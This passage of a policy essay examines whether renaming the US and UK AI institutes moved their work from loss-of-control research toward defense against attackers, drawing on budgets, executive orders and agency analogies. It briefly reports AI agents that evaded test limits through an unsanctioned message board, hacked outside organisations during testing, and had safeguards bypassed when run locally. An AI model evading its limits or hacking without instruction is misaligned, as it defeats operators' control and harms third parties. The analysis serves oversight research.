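| Overall ability | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points. By this formula, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. The center also found, in the Chinese company's favor, that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

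The May study measured the model's abilities and costs, but not how easily someone could hijack it or get past its refusals. The center resumed those tests in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping an AI agent develop tools for exploiting software flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models with public weights. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

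None of the main findings of these three studies concerns loss of control. The center did not report whether the models deceive their operators, try to copy themselves or resist being stopped, though it may have tested for this privately. It also evaluates American models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says this work led to better safeguards against biological misuse and fixes for security problems in its products. Both results concern adversaries, but OpenAI was giving examples rather than a full account.

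### Loss of control as a kind of security incident

The center has published advice on loss of control, but not test results. In October 2026 it wrote guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set.

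The definition separates accidents from attacks unusually clearly. If a hacker slips instructions to an agent, or someone builds a backdoor into a model, the resulting actions count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent makes payments or moves machinery without authorization.

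The advice comes largely from cybersecurity. Companies should give an agent access only to what it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and restrict any channel it could use to copy a model's weights. They should expect agents to find and exploit weak points in their defenses. They should also run drills, study near-misses and tell the government about incidents. Near-miss reporting is a long-standing practice in accident prevention, and aviation relies on it heavily. Townsend (2026) noted in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten practices are voluntary.

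This guidance is the strongest evidence against the view that security work displaced work on loss of control at the center. Two agencies devoted to countering adversaries helped write it. NIST as a whole also addressed accidents. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 people, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

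Still, advice on how companies should respond to an incident doesn't replace an estimate of how likely one is. The center can base the advice on existing cybersecurity standards, but to estimate the likelihood it would have to run tests like those of the UK institute. Its next major document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), returned to what people can do with AI. It asks for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

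### Directors, staff and money

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST has filled in, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

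These departures are poor evidence about how the center balances accident prevention and adversary defense. The administration objected to where Burns had worked, and nobody has shown that it wanted a security specialist instead. But losing two directors in a year makes it harder for any agency to defend work that its cabinet secretary hasn't asked for, and Lutnick's list did not include loss of control.

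The technical staff changed less than the leadership. As of July 2026, Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety. Transformer reported that the center was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. As at the UK institute, specialists hired under the old name stayed after it changed, as Wilson's account of organizational culture would predict. The center does not publish how many people work on each mission, so we cannot tell whether newer hires have different backgrounds.

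The center had few posts. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought its money for the year to about $15 million. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The US center has so few people that a request for another study of a Chinese model can easily displace other work.

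In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

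This could affect priorities more than the new names did, because one of the two supervisors is responsible for cybersecurity and neither is specifically responsible for accidents. Some critics worried instead that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. The center would also have to compete for attention in the White House. That same month, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

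### How Executive Order 14409 works

On June 2, 2026, after a spring in which AI models had become much better at hacking, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Much of it is about protecting computers. For example, it required the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing of frontier models.

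First, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They had to consult several officials, including the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST. The order does not mention the center.

Next, they had to set the level of hacking ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and defense officials. No Commerce official is named for this step.

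Developers can then ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals or utilities can strengthen their defenses before the model is widely available. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require licenses or advance permission.

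The order thus splits off one threat model, an attacker who uses AI to hack, into its own process, run by agencies with far more money and power than the center. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this could even help the center. If other agencies run the hacking tests, which produce clear scores, the center's staff can spend more time on dangers that are harder to measure. The order brought no new money, but most of the new duties fell on other agencies rather than on the center's small budget.

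In practice, the center kept testing models for hacking risks. In July it assessed the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute, and its GLM-5.2 study covered cyber safeguards. The split seems to have added a second group of hacking evaluators without clearly relieving the first of that work.

### Who covers the other risks?

A threshold based only on hacking can miss models that are dangerous in other ways. In the center's May study, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent, and DeepSeek V4 solved 32 percent. If the NSA set the threshold at half of those challenges, it would cover GPT-5.5 but not the other two. Yet all three models got at least 90 percent of the science questions right, so models that differ widely in hacking ability can have similar scientific knowledge. The real threshold is secret, and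 the science questions do not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

A model covered by the order would go through a process designed to measure hacking. The order does not direct evaluators to check whether the model helps with biological weapons or evades its monitors. That gap would remain even if, as the order's defenders could argue, a hacking threshold will usually catch the models that matter because the most capable models tend to be good at everything. GPT-5.5 did lead on all three kinds of task.

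The center remains responsible for biological and chemical risks under Lutnick's 2025 list, and can test for them when developers agree. No one has a comparable responsibility for loss of control. The closest measure is National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed three days after the order. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This protects the government as a customer, but it does not make anyone responsible for an AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment.

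The Congressional Research Service also sees the order as continuing "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety", such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. That description is fair for the order but less so for the center, which helped write the guidance on control incidents four months later.

### The halt to publications

In June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

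Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together, with the center publishing as much as it could. He based his case on innovation and competition with China and did not mention loss of control. He also said the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and the director may only have the power to decide which models are covered.

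The halt was narrower than some reports suggest, including the Associated Press's report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the center's publications shows that it released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, then the joint study with the UK institute, and later an assessment of GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai. The October guidance and the November draft followed.

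All three of those evaluations were of Chinese models. The center thus continued to publicize weaknesses in foreign AI but said little about its findings on American models, which came from the world's most capable companies and had far more American customers. That secrecy is hardest to justify for findings about accidents, because other developers could have used them. Publication was possible, since the UK institute disclosed unsanctioned behavior by AI agents in its tests and published results on OpenAI's models.

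### Blocking Mythos and Fable

Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, because of their hacking abilities. The center had little part in the decision, although it belongs to that department and specializes in testing such models.

According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, and former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The center also played only a small part when the administration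 delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The developers' documents also suggest that the center had less influence than the UK institute. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by the US center. The center might have reported its findings privately. But if its evaluations hardly affected a decision about hacking, the risk its government cared about most, a warning about loss of control would probably have had no more effect.

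### A bill to put "Security" in the name

Congress has never passed a law establishing the center, so a commerce secretary can rename it, change its tasks or close it. In late June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

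The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said this was too little for the center's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the amount at that stage. The bill also limits how many top technical specialists the center may employ, according to Roll Call. Obernolte proposed lifting that limit but withdrew this amendment too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure.

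A law could protect the center from another sudden change of instructions, but only for the work that Congress described in it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the center to keep doing much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". If the budget stayed near $20 million, the center would still have to choose among hacking tests, studies of foreign models and research on loss of control, and its name would be a reason to favor the first two.

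The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to accept that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with nuclear weapons. Moving the center there could reduce the pressure to promote AI companies, but it would put the center among people whose main work is national security.

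## Did the mandates cause these changes, or did events, money and politics?

The UK and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names amid other changes that could also have affected their work. From 2025 to 2026, a president hostile to AI regulation took office in the US, Britain changed prime ministers, and AI models became able to carry out cyberattacks largely on their own. Any of these changes could have led the institutes to move staff between accident prevention and adversary defense. A shift in an institute's work after its renaming is therefore weak evidence that the renaming caused the shift.

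The UK institute's reporting line also changed when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the institute's parent department, in July 2026. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. If the institute's work slowed in 2026, the move could be the reason. But when the directors wrote to Burnham about loss of control that November, they were working in his own office, and that may have helped their warning more than the institute's name hurt it.

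### Hacking models and runaway agents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few companies access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks autonomously. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads. These officials had never worked for an AI safety institute, and they focused on attackers immediately. An institute that still had "safety" in its name would have faced the same pressure to focus on attackers.

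If Mythos drew the UK institute toward work on hacking, the change should appear in 2026 and not soon after the renaming in February 2025. The institute's blog fits this timing, with no posts that mainly measured hacking ability in the rest of 2025 and seven in 2026. But yearly counts don't show when in 2026 the increase began, and models had been improving at hacking before April.

Other events drew attention to accidents. In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She asked what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments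 were still enough.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Washington was also alarmed after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked outsiders during testing. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The US center's guidance on control incidents followed in October. Lutnick's 2025 task list had not mentioned loss of control, so the summer's incidents explain that guidance better than the list does.

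The jump in hacking ability made both dangers worse, because an agent that breaks into a company without being told to uses skills that a criminal would also want. An institute with either name had a reason to study those skills.

Loss-of-control research at the UK institute grew in 2025, so events in 2026 cannot explain that growth. On March 5, 2026, a month before Mythos appeared, Narayan confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that this research was under way (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

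### How much money each body has

Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money as the US center, while the Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK's. The figures differ mainly because the Associated Press leaves out the center's loan, counting $10 million instead of $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The Associated Press may have reached eight rather than 8.8 by rounding or using a different exchange rate.

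The gap is much wider as a share of public spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share that the UK devotes to its institute.

This gap helps explain why the two bodies differ, but not why the US center changed. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen. The center got the loan before "safety" was removed from its name and had at least as much money afterward, so a budget cut cannot have caused any decline in its work on accidents. The UK institute's funding did grow. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for it in total until 2030, far less than £66 million a year. With that extra money, work on loss of control could grow even if the new mandate favored defense against attackers.

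A mandate's effect also depends on the institute's budget. Suppose a team that tests models for one kind of danger costs at least $5 million a year. A director with $15 million can pay for at most three teams, and will probably assign them to dangers the minister has named. A director with $88 million can cover the minister's whole list and still have money for other dangers. The same mandate could therefore end loss-of-control research at a poorly funded institute but not at a well-funded one.

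The Institute for Progress similarly estimates that the US center could run its core tests on $26 million a year. These check whether models help with weapons or hacking, and whether they contain Chinese propaganda or backdoors. The center would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it on AI readiness. The plan's tasks include joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how to understand and control models, but a center with $26 million could not spare staff for it.

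The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, including $16 million for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and vulnerabilities, and assessments of AI progress. Lutnick's instructions can explain this emphasis, but alarm about Mythos and GPT-5.5 cannot, because officials prepared the request before those models came out.

### The campaign against regulation

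The Trump administration's opposition to regulation could have reduced safety work at the US center whatever the center was called. It also explains why the center lost influence over security as well as safety, which a preference for adversary defense does not. An administration that only wanted the center to concentrate on attackers would have had little reason to stop it publishing or to give it such a small part in the decision on Mythos.

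American politics may have influenced the UK institute's new name too. On February 11, 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Peter Kyle announced the name three days later. He said it reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show that Kyle was responding to the US government.

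Politics explains the exclusion of bias and freedom of speech more easily than events do, because a rise in cyberattacks is no reason to stop studying discrimination. But work on bias had been weak for some time. In 2024, before any of the institutes concerned changed its name, Araujo and colleagues reported that critics thought the institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

### Institutes that kept the word "safety"

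Institutes that kept their names give some idea of what might have happened without a renaming. Suppose security's share of the work rose by 20 percentage points at a renamed institute and by 15 at one that kept its name. The renaming would account for the 5-point difference if the two institutes would otherwise have changed equally. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. No institute publishes the shares needed to apply it, but the direction of change is visible in some countries.

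Even in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues explained what these institutes' safety evaluations test for, their examples were cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

Japan offers the most informative comparison. It set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and has kept the name. In July 2026 the institute still described its role as promoting "the safe and secure use of AI" (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). It investigates AI safety, examines evaluation methods and helps create standards.

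Attackers nevertheless became more important to the Japan AI Safety Institute's work. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, in a draft that also warned of criminal misuse and disinformation, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. Slides from the institute show that the final plan also treated attacks that use AI as a new cybersecurity problem. The plan was dated December 23, more than three months before Mythos.

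*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office draft on strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists 13 government bodies that the institute works with. Four are the national security secretariat, the cybersecurity center, the police agency and the defense ministry. Others handle health, agriculture and transport, so the institute also has links to ministries that deal with ordinary accidents.

Mythos then sped up the change. In May Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she was ordering concrete measures against the new cyber threat (Adnkronos, *Responding to Mythos “Race Against Time”*, 2026). The next month the government gained access to the model to improve its defenses (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*, 2026). On June 19 it released a draft revision of its AI plan that named Mythos. The revision was expected to make the institute responsible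 for cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In*, 2026).

An institute can therefore take on more adversary defense while keeping "safety" in its name. But Japan doesn't show that mandates are unimportant, because its institute would get the hacking tests through a government instruction. Japan is also not a fully independent comparison, since its government used the UK institute's size as a benchmark ten months after the UK renaming and may have copied some of its priorities too. The Japanese institute's staff was due to double, so its accident work could grow even while becoming a smaller share of the total.

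Canada and Singapore also have institutes with "safety" in their names, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes their essays on how to test AI. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and how evaluators ran it. It would withhold only sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or hacking and tricks for getting past safeguards, which is a narrower restriction than the US halt on publications.

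The Singapore institute recommended testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, not only the models inside them, and measuring how a system reached a result as well as the result. These methods would help find ordinary malfunctions, but evaluators could also use them to study attacks. Neither essay shows how an institute divides its staff.

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and a law in force since January 2026 provides for such an institute. Members of the international network of these institutes met in Seoul in 2026, but the meeting summary describes no work by the Korean institute that would help distinguish the effects of mandates from those of events, money and politics.

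France chose a different design in early 2025, when it created INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, under the same secretariat as its cyber defense agency, ANSSI, together with the economy ministry. The French name uses *sécurité*, which in everyday speech can mean either safety or security. INESIA's essay, in the same collection, advises evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. An institute that follows this advice will tend to test whatever its government is deciding about. Whatever the institute is called, its tests will lean toward hacking if ministers are preparing measures against hackers and have no plans for loss of control.

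### A network that dropped "safety" without adding "security"

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The Japan AI Safety Institute dates the renaming to February 2026.

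The name mentions neither mission, so a preference for security cannot explain it. The official reason was that the science of evaluation had to keep up with AI, and Narayan added that people needed to trust the technology. Another reason may have been to avoid the word "safety", which the US had already removed from its own center's name, but nothing in the announcement suggests this.

The network's joint tests already covered both accidents and adversaries before it changed its name. In the first exercise, in November 2024, members tested a model's general knowledge, abilities in several languages and tendency to make things up. In 2025 they tested how well safeguards worked in ten languages, and later tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The main aim was to learn why different institutes get different results from the same test.

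Since the renaming, the members have worked mostly on methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation. By the Seoul meeting, the network had completed its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping good logs. The guide is equally useful for studying malfunctions and attacks. Members next plan to look closely at AI agents, which concern both missions.

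### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Renamed institutes move toward attackers soon afterwards, and others do not | Weak: Japan moved under its old name, and UK posts measuring hacking ability rose only in 2026 |
| Specific instructions | Work changes on the subjects that ministers name | Strong for the UK criminal misuse team and US studies of Chinese models |
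| Events | Institutes in several countries turn to the same danger at the same time | Strong for hacking after Mythos and for US guidance on control incidents, but not for UK loss-of-control work in 2025 |
| Money | Rich institutes keep several missions, while poor ones keep those their ministers name | Fits the UK–US difference, but US funding did not fall when the name changed |
| Politics | "Safety" disappears even where security does not replace it | Fits the network's new name and the US halt to publications, though officials gave other reasons |

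The mandates had their clearest effects through specific instructions. Lutnick's order to examine adversaries' AI, for example, led to the US center's studies of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had alarmed many governments, so that event also contributed to the studies.

No case isolates the effect of a name. The UK announced its new name together with a criminal misuse team, and Lutnick issued his task list along with the US center's new name. With so few institutes, even a perfect match between names and priorities would be weak evidence. Suppose the UK and US bodies had both moved further toward adversary defense than those of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. There are 15 ways to choose two institutes from six, so if names had no effect, the two renamed institutes would still have moved furthest about 7 percent of the time. That calculation assumes governments choose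 at random which institutes to rename, but a government already worried about attackers is more likely to put "security" in a name.

These cases do show that an institute can shift its focus toward attackers without changing its name, as Japan's did, and can expand its loss-of-control research after dropping "safety" from its name, as the UK's did. They do not show whether the UK institute would have expanded that research even more under its old name.

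Quarterly figures since 2023 for staff and spending in each risk area would resolve much of this question. If the share of security work rose in spring 2025, the UK renaming would be a likelier cause than Mythos, and if it rose in spring 2026, Mythos would be the likelier cause. Absolute numbers would show whether accident work shrank or only grew more slowly. An institute could publish these totals, and the number of private tests it ran on each danger, without revealing any method or result. Records of the projects managers turned down, and why, would be more useful still, because they could show directly whether security work had displaced something else.

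A larger budget for the US center would also be a useful test. If Congress provides the $27 million and the center begins testing American models for loss of control, lack of money was probably a large part of the problem. If all the new money goes to work on hacking and Chinese models, the center's instructions are the more likely cause.

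## What arrangements protect the mission that would lose attention?

When Congress moved the Coast Guard into a counter-terrorism department, many members worried that rescues, buoys and fisheries patrols would suffer. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 therefore barred officials from cutting this work below a set level without a new law. Congress gave FEMA a similar protection in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Pressures on both agencies have since tested these protections.

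### The Coast Guard's floor and its audits

Under section 888 of the act, now in the U.S. Code as *Preserving Coast Guard mission performance*, the secretary of homeland security may not "substantially or significantly reduce" the Coast Guard's missions, or its ability to perform them, unless Congress allows it. In an emergency, the secretary can waive this ban for up to 90 days after explaining the need to Congress. Other parts of the department may not take over Coast Guard ships or aircraft for continuing use, and the Coast Guard's commandant reports directly to the secretary.

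Congress also classified six of the 11 missions, including search and rescue, marine safety and fisheries enforcement, as non-homeland security missions. The other five, including port security and stopping drugs and migrants, were homeland security missions. The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, had to review all 11 each year, with particular emphasis on the non-homeland security missions.

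In its *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard’s Mission Performance (FY 2007)* (2008), the DHS Office of Inspector General found "a clear trend toward emphasizing the homeland security missions" and expected the other missions to keep missing their targets. The following fiscal year, the Coast Guard spent more hours on homeland security than on its other missions for the seventh year in a row, but the gap was narrowing, according to Maritime Professional's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009).

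By fiscal year 2013, the gap in hours had nearly closed. The House Subcommittee on Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation's *Attachment on Mission Funding and Resource Hours and Performance Measures* (2016) lists 285,848 resource hours for the six missions and 284,496 for homeland security. The Coast Guard met nine of its 12 targets for the six missions, compared with six of 11 for homeland security.

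The six missions' share of total hours had recovered more than the number of hours they received. Total hours had fallen by 17 percent in two years. Before the 2001 attacks, four of the six missions alone took about 298,000 hours a year by GAO's count, more than all six took in 2013, though the two counts may differ in method. Section 888 is also hard to credit with the recovery, because it had already been in force for years when the auditor saw effort moving away from these missions.

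Congress ended the yearly audit in December 2014. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *DHS OIG Mandates Revision Act of 2014* (2014), the audit contained only information the Coast Guard already reported, and made no recommendations. Congress had also assigned about 70 percent of the inspector general's workload, more than twice the usual share, which left little time for audits the office considered more useful.

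But the public could not read the Coast Guard's own report. HSToday reported GAO's finding that the Coast Guard had not released it since 2011, because department officials wanted to limit how many performance goals they shared. Ending the audit therefore removed the public's yearly account of hours by mission. In 2018 Congress required the Coast Guard to post a yearly update on its performance, but the U.S. Code's *Annual performance report* does not require the update to include hours or spending for each mission.

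The floor was tested again in August 2022, when the Coast Guard began sending extra ships to intercept migrants from Cuba and Haiti. By September 2024 it had sent 80 cutters, its larger vessels, and had pulled 38 of them entirely off other missions. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) found that fisheries hours fell by 34 percent between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. The Coast Guard missed three of its four fisheries targets, and ships that normally maintain buoys were holding migrants instead. Officials in one district thought the deployments might also have weakened search and rescue.

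Section 888 offered little protection here. Its bans apply mainly to the secretary and other parts of the department, but the Coast Guard was moving its own ships between missions. The law also doesn't say how large a cut has to be before it is "significant". Homeland security missions also competed with each other, as they had in 2001, and drug interdiction hours fell by 62 percent in two years.

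A floor can also preserve an existing shortage. In *Coast Guard*, McNeil (2026) told Congress that the Coast Guard struggles to keep enough experienced staff to inspect ships for safety, a problem GAO has reported for four decades. Congress has given the service nearly $25 billion for modernization, but McNeil found it unclear how the planned reforms fit the service's missions.

### FEMA goes to court

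The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 gave FEMA back most of the preparedness work it had lost, including the grants to states. It repeated the main bans in section 888 and made the administrator the president's principal adviser on emergency management. It also requires the administrator to have emergency management experience and at least five years as an executive. Legal Planet's *Noem’s Disastrous Reign at FEMA* (2026) describes this as an unusual degree of legal protection from a parent department.

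The law did not prevent FEMA from losing staff. More than 4,300 people, about 17 percent of the workforce, left in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). In the year to January 2026, FEMA lost 58 senior executives, compared with about 13 in a normal year. It had no Senate-confirmed administrator from January 2025 through at least July 2026, when its fourth acting head was in charge. For ten months, the secretary of homeland security had to approve every contract or grant above $100,000, which some officials said delayed their work.

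Late in 2025, department leaders told FEMA to submit a plan for cutting its staff by half. Labor groups sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Illston, ruled the plan unlawful because the 2006 law leaves staffing decisions to FEMA. ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026) reports that Illston ordered no specific remedy. The ruling alone did not save those jobs, because FEMA never made the full cut and had already begun rehiring some people after its leaders changed.

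Most of these losses came from a campaign to shrink the whole government, so they are weak evidence that security crowded out disaster relief. House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Stretched Thin* (2026) alleges that the department also diverted FEMA resources to immigration enforcement. Staff of the party opposed to the administration wrote it, but the diversion it alleges is exactly what the 2006 law was meant to prevent.

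A similar law for an AI institute could forbid ministers from reducing its ability to test for loss of control. To enforce it, a court would need a baseline, such as the number of staff on that work in a given year, and neither the UK institute nor the US center publishes one. The case would also need someone with a legal right to sue. FEMA's employees had jobs at stake, but it might be hard to find such a person if an institute quietly stopped studying whether models deceive their operators. Congress or Parliament could instead require the institute to tell a committee before closing a research team.

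### A safety check on security changes

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 73.58 applies to individual decisions instead of budgets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued it in 2009 as part of new security rules for power reactors. Before changing its equipment, procedures or security, a plant must "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security". If it finds a conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and take steps to maintain both safety and security.

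Suppose a plant's security manager wants to put a locked fence across a walkway that operators may need in an emergency to reach and operate a valve by hand. The rule requires the plant to identify this conflict before it builds the fence, and the plant could then move the fence or give operators a way through. The rule also covers work that could weaken security. A repair crew's scaffold might help an intruder climb over a barrier or block a guard's view, so the plant may need an extra guard until the crew takes it down.

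Part of the pressure for such a rule came from outside the industry. In 2003 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a California group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, petitioned the commission to make plants check whether proposed changes would weaken their protection against sabotage. Plants already had to evaluate many changes for their effect on accidents.

The harm the rule has prevented is difficult to measure, because a conflict that staff resolve in advance causes no accident. The rule also requires plants to look only for harmful effects, not for missed benefits, so it would not have led anyone to notice that equipment meant for responding to a terrorist attack could help after a tsunami.

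An AI institute could adopt this kind of check without creating a new body or reserving money. For example, before starting a hacking test, the security team would have to ask loss-of-control researchers what the AI agent might do if it ignored its instructions. The UK institute learned how much this question matters when agents in one of its routine cyber tests acted against real people and organizations. Before withholding a finding for security reasons, staff would have to ask which developers need it to prevent accidents. But the check would not help a mission that had already lost its specialists, because nobody would be left to object.

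### The EU's list of four risks

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

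The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

For each risk, the company first writes scenarios of how its model could lead to harm. It then gathers evidence, including tests meant to bring out the model's full abilities, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Next, it compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office when it releases the model and continues to monitor the model afterwards.

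A company that signs the code therefore cannot test only for hacking and weapons. The code gives loss of control a stronger position than Lutnick's task list for the US center does. But companies define their own risk levels and choose many of their own tests. A company could run hundreds of hacking tasks and only a few weak tests for deception, and still have an entry for all four risks. The AI Office would need enough specialists of its own to notice the imbalance.

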